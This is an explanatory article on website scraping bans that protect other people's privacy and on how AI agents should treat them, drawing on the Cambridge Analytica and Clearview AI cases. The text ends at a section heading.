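# Website scraping bans that protect other users' privacy, and whether AI agents should defer to them

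## What does it mean for a scraping ban to protect other users?

A scraping ban is a website's statement that software may not collect its pages. Shops, newspapers, social networks and race-results services publish such bans, usually in their terms of service. Many bans protect the company's prices or articles, or limit its server costs. Others cover pages that are mostly about people, such as profiles, photos, posts and training logs. Breaking one of these can harm users who have no part in the dispute between the company and the scraper. The issue drew wide public attention after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the Facebook data of millions of people through an app that most of them had never installed, and again after Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from photos it had copied from the web.

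AI agents raise the question of scraping bans again. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as browsing and filling in forms, to complete a task for a user. Collecting a few hundred profiles used to require a programmer or slow manual work, but a user can now have an agent do it with a one-sentence instruction. Unlike a simple script, an agent can also read the ban, so somebody has to decide how it should respond.

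### Scraping and the forms a ban takes

Scraping means collecting information from web pages by software instead of by hand. The result is usually a table of text gathered from many pages. In *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on scraping and privacy, Solove and Hartzog (2025) exclude manual copying and pasting because software makes it so much easier to gather and keep information at a scale no one would attempt by hand. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, but they reject a blanket prohibition because search engines, web archives, journalists and researchers all scrape. An agent that opens profiles one at a time in an ordinary browser and copies the details into a spreadsheet is also scraping, even if its clicks resemble a person's.

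A site's operator can state a ban in several places, most commonly the terms of service. In an overview of US scraping law, the law firm Ropes & Gray distinguishes terms that a visitor accepts by ticking a box or clicking a button from terms that purport to bind anyone who browses the site. Some companies claim both kinds of agreement. Strava, a service where runners and cyclists log their workouts, states that people agree to its terms by creating an account or just by accessing the site.

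A ban can also appear in robots.txt, a plain text file in which the operator lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that move through the web by following links) should leave alone. The line "Disallow: /members/" puts every member page off limits. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of workshop slides, the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with the file in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, made it a proposed standard in 2022. The standard, *RFC 9309*, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". The reason it gives for the rules is that a visit to every page may be inconvenient for the service's owner, and it does not cite privacy as a reason. The format has no field for a reason, so an agent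 that finds the member pages disallowed cannot tell from that line whether the operator meant to protect the members or the server.

Operators also put notices on the page itself, such as a line above a member directory forbidding automated copying. An agent is more likely to see a notice than the terms, which are usually on a separate page, and a notice can include the reason for the ban. A company that has identified a scraper can send it a cease-and-desist letter, which bans that party alone.

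A stated rule against scraping restricts only those who choose to follow it, unlike a rate limit, which caps how many pages a visitor can load in a given time, or a login wall, which shows pages only to account holders.

One company's terms can contain several bans with different beneficiaries. Strava's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids automated systems that send "more requests to Strava than a human can reasonably produce" in the same time with a browser. That clause protects the servers. A separate clause, which Strava also quoted in a filing with California's Attorney General, forbids "collecting or harvesting any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual" from the service. An agent that opened one profile a minute would get through 400 of them in under seven hours. It would arguably stay within the first rule, since a determined person could keep up that pace,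 and it would plainly break the other. The harvesting clause does not even mention automation, and read literally it covers a person with a notebook. (In the filing, Strava cited it as one of the rules that would catch foreign political interference, which suggests that the company had more in mind than nosy neighbours.)

### The running club

Suppose a user wants to invite all 400 members of a running club to a race, and asks an agent to build a spreadsheet of their names, employers, and usual routes and running times. The information is on a fitness site whose terms forbid automated collection "to protect our members".

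The site is invented, but this kind of scraping is common. Heisler (2026), in *Your IRONMAN Athlete Profile, Including Photos, is Being Scraped by Third Parties*, told triathletes that their results and photos were ending up in many places outside Ironman's own system. The user's stated purpose, a race invitation, is friendly, and nothing suggests that it is a lie. The finished file would still record where and at what hour each of 400 people runs, without their knowledge.

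The agent acts on instructions from its principals: the user, the developer that trained the model, and the deployer, which is the business that built the model into a product (sometimes the developer itself). Anyone else the task affects, or the agent encounters while doing it, is a non-principal. Here, the non-principals include the platform, which is the company that runs the fitness site, and the 400 runners. The runners are also the data subjects, meaning the people the information is about, regardless of who posted or stores it.

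A person can be a data subject without having an account, like a friend at the edge of a group photo that a club member uploads. The user may be a data subject too, since a user who belongs to the club has a row in the spreadsheet. Strava's recent changes treat a user's own data differently from other members' data. On June 1, 2026, it launched a connector that, according to its help page, lets subscribers ask an AI assistant such as Claude about their own activities and training load. The same day, it told developers that on September 1 it would remove the data feeds listing a club's members and their activities. The connector gives a runner a permitted way to share her own row with an AI assistant, but removing the feeds takes away a permitted way for software to fetch the other 399 rows.

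### Prices and profiles

A user might instead ask the agent for the prices of 400 running shoes from a shop whose terms forbid automated collection in the same words the fitness site uses. Scraping them may hurt the shop, since a rival could undercut it or the traffic could slow its pages, but the table would contain no data about other people. *Web Scraping*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes scraping that lets shoppers compare prices among the many kinds that do not harm privacy. EPIC is a US advocacy group that campaigns for regulating the scraping of personal data, so it has reason to portray scraping as harmful, which makes this concession more credible.

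Profiles are different because, according to EPIC, people whose profiles have been scraped can no longer limit who sees the information, decide what it is used for, or delete it. For example, a runner can later remove her usual route from the fitness site, but it will stay in the user's spreadsheet and in any copies the user has shared.

A scraping ban protects other users to the extent that breaking it would harm them, and not only the company. The ban's wording is a poor guide to this. A shop could write "to protect our customers" in a ban that covers only shoe prices, while a bare "Disallow: /members/" may protect thousands of people without mentioning them. The data an agent would collect is a better guide. For example, a second-hand marketplace shows the price of a bicycle beside the seller's name and town. An agent that records only the prices collects nothing about the sellers, but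 one that records whole listings from the same pages, under the same ban, creates a list of people who own expensive bicycles and the towns they live in.

### Where the platform and its members part

A fitness site is not its runners' representative, though their interests sometimes coincide. In 2026, Strava put public profiles and club listings behind a login and began requiring developers on its standard tier to hold a subscription, at about $11.99 a month. TechRepublic's *Strava Tightens API Access as AI Scraping Concerns Grow Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that the company had confirmed only months earlier that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious interest in making its data hard to copy. But the login also benefits a member who doesn't want strangers reading her profile, whatever Strava's motive.

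A scraping ban can conflict with the wishes of some of the people whose data it covers. *Cease and Desist* (the5krunner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 HYROX, which organises indoor fitness races, gave at least eight results and analytics sites seven days to stop scraping its data. Athletes stood to lose the tools that break their race times down into splits. Many of them wanted the scraping to continue, though others presumably did not.

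A platform's interests can also conflict with its users' when it shares data they would rather it withheld. Reddit's user agreement forbids commercial exploitation of the site, and in 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for allegedly taking its data to train models without permission. Yet Reddit gives access to AI companies that sign a formal licence, as Ropes & Gray describe. The ban therefore does little for a Reddit user who does not want her posts in a training set. A licence may include conditions that help her, such as a duty to honour deletions, but the ban alone mostly determines whether Reddit can control access to the data and charge for it.

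In all of these disputes, the people whose data is at issue are bystanders. Solove and Hartzog observe that they are neither the scraper nor the scraped site, and that courts have rarely heard from them or considered their interests in decades of scraping cases. In the running club case, the user represents their own interests and the platform claims to speak for its members as well as itself, but nobody has asked the runners what they want.

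### Obeying a ban and weighing the people behind it

Whether an agent must obey a scraping ban as an instruction and whether it must give weight to the people the ban may protect are questions with different answers, for different reasons. Discussions of what an agent should do about a ban often conflate them.

Whether an agent should obey an instruction depends on who gives it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, names Anthropic, operators (its word for deployers) and users as the principals. It treats instructions that the model finds in a web page or document as information, with no authority of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions. Under both documents, the fitness site has no authority to instruct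 the agent. A principal can still require the agent to follow the ban. For example, if the deployer has told the agent to respect websites' terms, the agent should comply with the ban because the deployer's instruction requires it.

How much weight a scraping ban deserves depends on who would be harmed by breaking it. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions count from people whose interests count, and they ask the model to keep caring about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing it. The runners are worse placed than that other side because they are absent and cannot object. OpenAI's account covers people like them less directly. It lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals, but the model should not pursue those goals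 on its own initiative. It has the model consider outsiders mainly through hard rules and through guidance to keep side effects small and proportionate to the task.

Whether an agent must obey a scraping ban is a separate question from whether scraping would affect other users' privacy. The 400 people whose names and running routes would go into the spreadsheet have an interest in who holds that information, and it would be just as strong if the site had never published a ban. The agent therefore can't ignore their privacy just because web pages have no authority over it. But it also doesn't have to obey a ban just because the ban protects people. Otherwise, any website could control what agents do by claiming to protect someone, and a shop could stop a price comparison by adding a line about its customers' safety.

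An agent can learn from a ban even if it has no duty to obey it. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about emails, saying that Claude should not simply follow instructions in an email but should take into account that they are there. From the words "to protect our members", the agent learns that the company objects, that the user may run into trouble for going ahead, and that the runners may have posted their routes on the understanding that nobody would collect them in bulk. The last point concerns the runners' interests, but the ban is only evidence for it. That evidence would be weaker if the company sold the same data to advertisers, and stronger if members had asked for the rule.

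## What did Cambridge Analytica show about one person's consent exposing others?

Like the 400 runners, most of the people whose data reached Cambridge Analytica were never asked what they wanted. The data came from a personality quiz app on Facebook, which about 300,000 people installed and which collected information on up to 87 million. The app used an interface that Facebook had built for outside developers, so it didn't bypass a ban, though people often remember the episode as scraping. Facebook allowed the app to collect data on tens of millions of people who had never seen the quiz, without their consent.

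### The quiz app

In its 2019 complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, explained how one person's consent exposed others. Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL, a British group of companies. Its managers wanted to sell voter profiles to American campaigns, and they had learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they had "liked". In early 2014 they approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university who had worked with Facebook data.

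Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in 2007. In the early versions, according to a case summary on the legal news site Mondaq, a user could consent to sharing her friends' data as well as her own. In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version of the interface without this "friends permission". The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps kept the permission for another year. Kogan's app was valuable because it was already on Facebook and so still had this access.

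That June, Kogan's new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL and converted his old lab app for the project. Over the summer, the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans, who earned a few dollars for answering questions and letting the app read their Facebook data. At first, half of them refused to share the data, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a reassurance that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app downloaded each installer's Facebook user ID, which leads straight to a profile. It also took their gender, birth date, city, likes and list of friends. The friends never saw the reassurance, and according to the FTC, the app took much the same data about them, plus their names.

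Kogan used the installers' survey answers to train an algorithm to score personality from likes alone. He then ran it on the installers' friends, who had not taken the survey. GSR matched the scored profiles to American voter records and passed the results to SCL, first for 11 states and later for the other 39. The data covered about 30 million identifiable Americans.

Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the FTC treated these facts as undisputed, as Commissioner Phillips explained in the agency's opinion in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*. Independent evidence from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), supports the account. The ICO searched seized servers and emails and, in a letter to Parliament, described the same collection of data from people who installed the app and from their friends.

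### About 290 people for each installer

The ICO's letter gives both of the best-known totals, including Facebook's own estimate that 87 million people were affected. Dividing that by the 300,000 people who installed the app gives 290, so each person who agreed exposed, on average, about 289 who had not. The average installer must have had more friends than that, because the total counts a friend of two installers only once.

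The FTC gives lower figures, partly because it counts only installers in the United States. National figures from Britain and Canada are lower still, but the number of people exposed per installer is much higher. The Canadian figures come from CIPPIC (2026), a law clinic that appeared in the Canadian litigation over the app.

| Where | Installers | People exposed | People per installer | Figures from |
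|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 300,000 | up to 87 million | 290 | ICO |
| US installers and their friends | 250,000–270,000 | 50–65 million | 185–260 | FTC |
| UK | 1,040 (or 1,765) | at least 1 million | 960 (or 570) | ICO |
| Canada | 272 | over 600,000 | 2,200 | CIPPIC |

The installers' own friend lists can't explain the Canadian ratio, because each of the 272 would have needed about 2,200 Canadian friends, with none in common. Most of the Canadians were presumably friends of people abroad, mainly of the Americans whom Qualtrics was paying. If so, the total would have barely changed even if Canada's privacy regulator had persuaded all 272 not to install the app.

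### Facebook's permission and the friends' consent

When the story broke in March 2018, Facebook denied that there had been a data breach. Grewal (2018), the company's deputy general counsel, wrote in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that "everyone involved gave their consent". According to Fortune (2018), Facebook said Kogan had obtained the data "in a legitimate way and through the proper channels" but had broken the rules by passing it on. Cambridge Analytica answered that it had hired him to collect data only in ways those rules allowed.

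By Facebook's account, then, no ban covered the collection. The app requested records from Facebook's servers, which sent them. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal has called this scraping, although the app did not copy web pages. The ICO's letter also mentions a "data scraping exercise", which SCL was considering to add to the data Kogan supplied.

Facebook's distinction between proper collection and improper transfer was less clear than its lawyers suggested. On May 6, 2014, Kogan asked to keep his wider access for research beyond the one-year grace period. According to the ICO, Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms. But Facebook left the app connected, and Kogan continued collecting data after he signed with SCL four weeks later.

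Grewal's claim about consent applies at most to the people who installed the app, and the app had misled them. Their friends "consented" only by not changing a setting, since the app could read the data of any friend who had not restricted such sharing in Facebook's privacy controls. A friend who wanted to keep her birthday out of the database would have had to find that control and change it before somebody she knew took a quiz. The ICO concluded in 2018 that Facebook had given developers access to users' information without sufficiently clear and informed consent, including information about people who were, in Computer Weekly's summary, simply "friends" of an app's users.

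A person who installed the app could agree to share her own birth date, but not her friend's. The friend had let her see it, which didn't give her the authority to license it to a company. Facebook allowed the collection, but it couldn't consent on behalf of users' friends.

Some uses of a friend's data don't need the friend's consent. People upload group photos, tell stories about their cousins and let email programs read their address books, and ordinary life online would stop if everyone affected had to consent each time. Perhaps these uses are acceptable because they fit the setting in which the friend shared the data, which is the idea behind contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. But the installer's consent still doesn't count as the friend's. Kogan's use needed its own justification, and the friends could not have expected their data to end up in a voter database.

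An agent that took the absence of a scraping ban as permission to collect profiles would have approved the quiz app, because it would have found no ban.

### Penalties, settlements and the Canadian case

The friends made up more than 99 percent of the people in the data, yet none of the three counts against Cambridge Analytica was based on their lack of consent. The first concerned the false reassurance to installers. The other two concerned the company's claims about Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Phillips found the company liable on all three. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, agreed to settlements that included destroying the data and any algorithms derived from it. In a related case, Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty for deceiving users about how much they could control the privacy of their information.

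In Britain the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. Facebook agreed to pay in October 2019 without admitting liability, as the law firm Hunton reported. Nix received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

Canadian courts have addressed the consent question more directly. The Privacy Commissioner found that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent for what it disclosed to apps. A Federal Court judge dismissed the case in 2023, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in September 2024. The appeal judges also held that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform without adequately supervising them, according to EverythingGP's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case* (2025). The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal on March 19, 2026, and reserved judgment. In *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against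 Facebook reach nation's top court*, Swift (2026) reported that the justices repeatedly challenged Facebook's lawyer on whether its policies had allowed meaningful consent.

None of these proceedings could reliably recover the data. Facebook had demanded its deletion in December 2015, and both Kogan and SCL certified that they had complied. The FTC nevertheless alleged in 2019 that others still held the data or models built on it. The ICO found material that appeared to come from the project in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with little sign of effective security. It also found evidence that people had shared the material with staff at two universities.

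### Did the profiles change any votes?

Cambridge Analytica probably profiled far fewer of the consenting users' friends accurately than its reputation implies, though nobody can put a number on it. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was an exaggeration. Its analysts mostly used free, widely available software. The ICO judged that the models' predictions were likely much less accurate for people outside the training data, which included the friends. Some of SCL's staff also doubted the work.

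The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but it couldn't establish which data went into which campaign. It ruled out the Brexit referendum because the data Kogan had supplied concerned American voters. A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that investigated the affair objected in Byline Times (2020) that the ICO's letter was a narrow reply to a narrow question and left out newer evidence, including a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's efforts to deter African-American voters. The complaint about the letter's scope is reasonable, but measuring the adverts' effect would still require comparing people who saw adverts based on the profiles with similar people who did not, and that comparison is missing.

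The objection about consent holds even if the adverts had no effect. SCL's system held records that linked a person's name, address and voting history to a guess about her personality, and she was included because a friend had taken a quiz.

### An agent logged in as its user

An agent that works in its user's browser is often signed in as the user. It can open whatever her friends have shared with her but not with the public, such as a restricted photo album, a post in a closed group or a phone number that only contacts can see. A scraper without an account could reach none of this. The agent is in roughly the same position as Kogan's app was, with one person's consent and access to several hundred people's information.

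The comparison holds only for some tasks. Suppose a user asks whether Saturday's party has moved, and the agent finds the answer in a friend's post. The information has reached the person the friend wrote it for, and the agent has only saved the user some scrolling. But suppose the user sells insurance and wants the birthdays, towns and employers of all 290 friends in a spreadsheet of sales leads. She consents equally to both tasks, but few of her friends would think they had agreed to the second when they accepted her friend request.

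She could build that spreadsheet by hand, and anybody who posts to 290 people accepts some risk of gossip. But that risk is usually limited by how much trouble a friend will go to. People have much less reason to expect that one of those 290 will use software to go through ten years of their posts in an afternoon.

An agent that saves data to a spreadsheet on one user's laptop exposes far fewer people than Cambridge Analytica did. The spreadsheet covers one circle of friends, whereas Kogan pooled the friend lists of some 300,000 people into one database. Whether this difference lasts depends on the companies that run agents, because the pages an agent reads typically pass through their servers. If a company kept and combined what its agents read for 300,000 users, it would expose their friends on a similar scale.

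### LinkedIn's export file

LinkedIn is about to narrow a feature that works like a smaller version of the friends permission. Members can download a file of their connections that currently includes employers, job titles and some email addresses. Starting December 20, 2026, LinkedIn will leave out those three items, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access*. The file will still include names, profile links and connection dates.

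LinkedIn says the aim is "improving the privacy protections of your connections", and there is good reason to believe it. A single download copies the details of hundreds of people who had no part in the decision. When LinkedIn began withholding email addresses by default in 2018, TechCrunch noted that some users hadn't realised any connection could export their address to a spreadsheet. The new limit also doesn't affect ordinary use. Connections' details remain visible on the site, as Endicott (2026) pointed out in *You have until December 20 to export your full LinkedIn connections spreadsheet*, so a member can still look up where an old colleague works.

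The change also makes LinkedIn harder to leave, because a departing member will take away a list of names and links that lead back to LinkedIn. Facebook used a similar argument in 2010, when it told Google that users owned their own email addresses but not their friends'. TechCrunch observed that this conveniently stopped rivals from rebuilding the network elsewhere. LinkedIn has other commercial reasons to restrict access to profile data. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that it removed profiles from customers' sales software unless they bought a higher tier (Rijo, 2026, *LinkedIn faces antitrust class action over Sales Navigator 10-license minimum*). LinkedIn had not yet replied when the article appeared.

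The removal of the email column is the hardest to explain as privacy protection. Before the change, LinkedIn told members on its help page that some addresses were missing from their files because each connection could choose whether to allow the download. Since the default was no, the remaining addresses should mostly have belonged to people who had chosen to allow it, and removing them overrides that consent. Privacy is a more convincing explanation for removing employers and job titles, which people list for visitors to their profiles and rarely with a stranger's sales database in mind.

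An agent could undo much of the new limit. After December 20, a user with 800 connections might ask an agent to open each profile and copy the missing columns back into her file. She is entitled to view every one of those pages, but she would again be the only person who had agreed to the file, except for any connections who had switched on the old email setting. Those connections had at least agreed to let their contacts download their email address, which is more than the quiz-takers' friends had agreed to.

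## What did Clearview AI show about bans that are ignored?

Unlike Kogan's quiz app, which collected its data with Facebook's permission, Clearview AI built its database without asking the sites it copied. The American company sells face searches to the police. BuzzFeed News reported that it claimed to have scraped more than 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. After The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, platforms told Clearview to stop. Clearview kept scraping, and its database is now many times larger.

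### From a photo to a name

Clearview's clients use it to identify people. The company's scrapers copy images from public web pages, along with each page's address and any caption. If a photo comes from a social media profile, they also copy the profile's name and description. According to the findings of fact in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British judgment, software then discards the images that contain no face and turns each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers. Similar faces get similar numbers, so the system can store them close together and find them quickly.

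A police officer who wants to identify someone uploads a photo, such as a still from a security camera. The system converts that face into numbers as well, compares them with the stored ones, and returns up to 120 pictures with links to the pages they came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. The officer decides whether the pictures show the same person and can follow the links to look for a name, employer or home town.

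A search like this links pages that were previously unconnected. A woman might appear in a race photo on one site, in a friend's wedding album on another and on her employer's staff page. Her name may be on only one of the three, but anyone with a picture of her face can now connect her name to the other two.

Clearview had over 3 billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). (Another paragraph of the judgment has 3 billion "individuals", presumably a slip, since that was about 40 percent of humanity at the time.) The UK findings give a total of over 20 billion in October 2022, growing by an estimated 75 million a day. At that rate it would have reached about 100 billion by September 2025. But according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's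 *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* (2025), a US immigration enforcement contract from that month mentions only "50+ billion facial images", so either the growth slowed or the estimate was too high.

### The platforms' letters

Twitter was among the platforms that wrote to Clearview in early 2020. It demanded that the company stop taking photos and other data from the site "for any reason" and delete what it already had, as Newcomb (2020) reported in Fortune. The ban was unambiguous, and Clearview couldn't say it had never read it, as a scraper might say about a site's terms.

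Clearview answered that the photos were public. It later made the same argument to Canada's privacy regulators, saying that publicly available information was exempt from consent requirements, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*. This would be a good defence against an accusation of hacking, since anyone could open those pages. It is a weaker reply to a demand to stop copying, because someone who lets strangers look at a photo has not agreed to let a company measure the face in it and keep the measurements indefinitely.

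No platform appears to have taken Clearview to court, perhaps because a lawsuit would have cost money and a face search for the police didn't compete with social networks or draw away their advertisers. Reddit, by contrast, sued Anthropic over the kind of posts it licenses to other AI companies. If platforms mostly sue when scraping threatens their revenue, users can't rely on them to enforce a ban when scraping harms only the users.

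### People with no account and no setting

Many people are probably in Clearview's database because someone else uploaded their picture to a site they never used. A guest in another person's wedding album, for example, may not know the photo exists and, unlike the friends in the Cambridge Analytica data, has no privacy setting to change.

In a joint report in 2021, Canada's privacy regulators objected that Clearview had collected images of people's faces from third parties rather than from the people themselves, and that the images included children. They also considered face data unusually sensitive because a face identifies a person and changes little over time. A person can't replace their face as they would a leaked password.

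The scraping ban was the only protection the site offered people without accounts. They had never agreed to the site's terms, so they couldn't easily complain that Clearview had broken them.

### The Illinois settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the first remedy that changed how Clearview does business. It sued in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) restricts what companies may do with face measurements and lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The two sides settled in May 2022. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026), a federal appeals ruling in a later case, the main terms were a permanent order against giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with BIPA, and an opt-out programme for Illinois residents.

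Clearview's customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in their security footage. Since the settlement, if not earlier, they have included only government agencies and their contractors. This benefits the people in the photos, because a shop can no longer look up whoever walks in. But Clearview kept scraping photos and letting police search them.

Clearview also tried to keep Illinois out of its database. It blocked photos whose location data placed them in the state, and it stopped analysing faces from servers with Illinois addresses or from sites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their web address. The location filter can't have caught much, because social networks usually strip location data from photos during upload, and Clearview estimated that only 2 percent of its images still had any. A Chicago resident's holiday picture from Florida, posted on a national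 social network, could pass all of these filters.

### Fines that Clearview hasn't paid

Regulators in Europe and Australia also found against the company, but with less effect. In *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, Privacy International, a British campaign group, lists reprimands from the UK, France, Italy, Greece, Austria, the Netherlands and Australia, and says Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" the fines. The group made some of the original complaints, so it is not neutral, but journalists have reached a similar view. In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), Vlačihová described the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing data protection law, and wrote that the test was not going well. The fines are hard to collect because a regulator has little to seize from a company with no office in its country.

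The British case has gone furthest in examining whether a regulator has any authority over such a company. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview just over £7.5 million for scraping UK residents' images into a face recognition database open to any Clearview customer, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A few British clients had tried the service, running 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine all of Clearview's customers were abroad. The company argued that UK data protection law did not cover a foreign firm serving foreign police and security agencies.

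A first tribunal agreed in October 2023, deciding that work for foreign states lay outside the law. It did accept that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour in Britain. It reasoned that describing behaviour takes a verb, so smoking, driving or meeting a friend counts as behaviour, but a person's height or date of birth does not.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision. The judges held that the exemption Clearview relied on covers only activities that states have reserved for themselves. They rejected Clearview's claim that its work was effectively merged with its clients' work, finding the two no more merged than the sides of any other deal involving electronic data. Clearview also could not rely on the principle that countries must respect one another's governments. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that this principle gives no immunity to a private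 company selling a service on commercial terms.

The tribunal also interpreted "monitoring" broadly, to include collecting data so that somebody can look at it later if the need arises. Clearview had said that it only gathered data passively and that nobody was watching. On the tribunal's reasoning, collecting information about people can count as monitoring even before anyone has searched it.

The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the law back to the lower tribunal, and Clearview appealed. The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors anyone, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*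 (Burt, 2026) reports the company's position that it doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end its business. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026, four and a half years after the fine.

### "Publicly available" in Canada

Canadian courts have directly addressed the argument that Clearview gave the platforms. Four Canadian privacy commissioners began investigating the company in early 2020, and it left the Canadian market during the investigation. But it refused to delete Canadians' faces and said it could not. In December 2021, British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview to make its best efforts to stop collecting the faces of people in the province without their consent, and to delete those it had. Clearview lost its first court challenge to the order in 2024 and its appeal in February 2026.

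On appeal, Clearview argued that British Columbia had no authority over it because its crawler collected images regardless of location, so any faces from the province were incidental. The court reasoned that a business that depends on collecting faces from everywhere, and says it can't exclude British Columbia, needs access to the province. If Clearview were right, any firm with a global crawler would be immune from domestic privacy law. Clearview warned that, under the court's approach, a single photo of one British Columbian would bring a foreign company under the province's rules. The court answered that this case was about the systematic collection of billions of images, and did not decide whether a single photo would be enough.

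British Columbia's privacy law exempts public information in publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. Clearview argued that public blogs and social media pages also count as publications. The commissioners thought social media was different because people keep some control over what they post there, and can later take down a photo or make a profile private. If every public page counted as a publication, that control would mean little, because a company could keep whatever it had already copied. The court found the commissioners' reading of the law reasonable.

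The law also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioners found that Clearview's purpose failed this test, partly because a commercial service for the police had nothing to do with why people had posted their pictures. The court upheld that finding too. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 to hear a further appeal, and that court's docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), still showed no decision that June.

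In neighbouring Alberta, Clearview also challenged the commissioner's order on free speech grounds under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, as Samra, of the law firm Gowling WLG, has described. The argument deserves some sympathy, because an ordinary image search engine also copies pictures of people without asking them, and a strict consent rule would shut it down too. But this is mainly an objection to the consent rule. A regulator can still distinguish the two businesses by requiring an appropriate purpose, since a search engine mostly leads visitors to a page that its owner wanted them to find, while Clearview uses the page to identify the people on it for the police.

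### A settlement paid in shares

In the United States, people in the photos brought a class action against Clearview. The retired judge who mediated the talks said the company couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake if Clearview went public or was sold. At the company's January 2024 valuation, the stake was worth about $52 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand a share of revenue in cash. Clearview accepted no new limits on its scraping as part of the settlement.

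Class members would get more the better Clearview did. Two of them objected that this tied their compensation to "the continuation and expansion of the invasion of privacy" they had sued over.

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval of the settlement, but for another reason. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. Every representative who approved the deal belonged to one of the better-paid groups, so nobody had negotiated for those who would receive the least. All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others.

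The judges did not object in principle to a settlement that let the scraping continue. The plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview copied and analyzed photos that were already public, not that it used hacking or trickery. The objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated, and the court left it to legislators to weigh the harms of such a database against its uses. An Illinois resident and an Ohio resident in the same photo therefore have claims of very different strength, because Illinois has BIPA and Ohio has no similar law. The case has gone back to the district court, and the class currently has no settlement.

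### Solving crimes

Supporters of Clearview say it helps the police find criminals and victims they could not otherwise identify. The trial judge in the class action worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity, but also noted that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations.

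Missing-person cases show why supporters want the database to be so large. Someone who has never been arrested won't be in a police archive of arrest photos but might be in a stranger's holiday album. A database of volunteers would miss most of the people an investigator is looking for. The benefit therefore depends on collecting the faces of people who did not agree to it, which the platforms' bans forbade.

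The size of the benefit is unclear. Clearview scored above 99 percent in a US government accuracy test, but that test measures how well the software compares faces, and an accurate match may still add nothing to a case. One man told BuzzFeed News that the service returned no matches when he tried it on two people he knew, but that trial is too small to prove much. A useful estimate would compare investigations that used Clearview with similar ones that did not.

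Clearview told the Canadian commissioners that any harm to a person in its database would come from the police and not from Clearview. This is hard to accept from a company that collects faces only so the police can search them. Clearview also ignored how varied those searches are. Its immigration enforcement contract of September 2025, worth $9.2 million, covers "identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects" in a broad range of investigations. Someone might want the police to use her holiday photos to find a missing child but not to deport people, and she has no way to limit their use to the first purpose.

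The searches are also getting broader. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing an AI tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. Until now, an officer had to follow the links by hand.

### What kept photos out of the database

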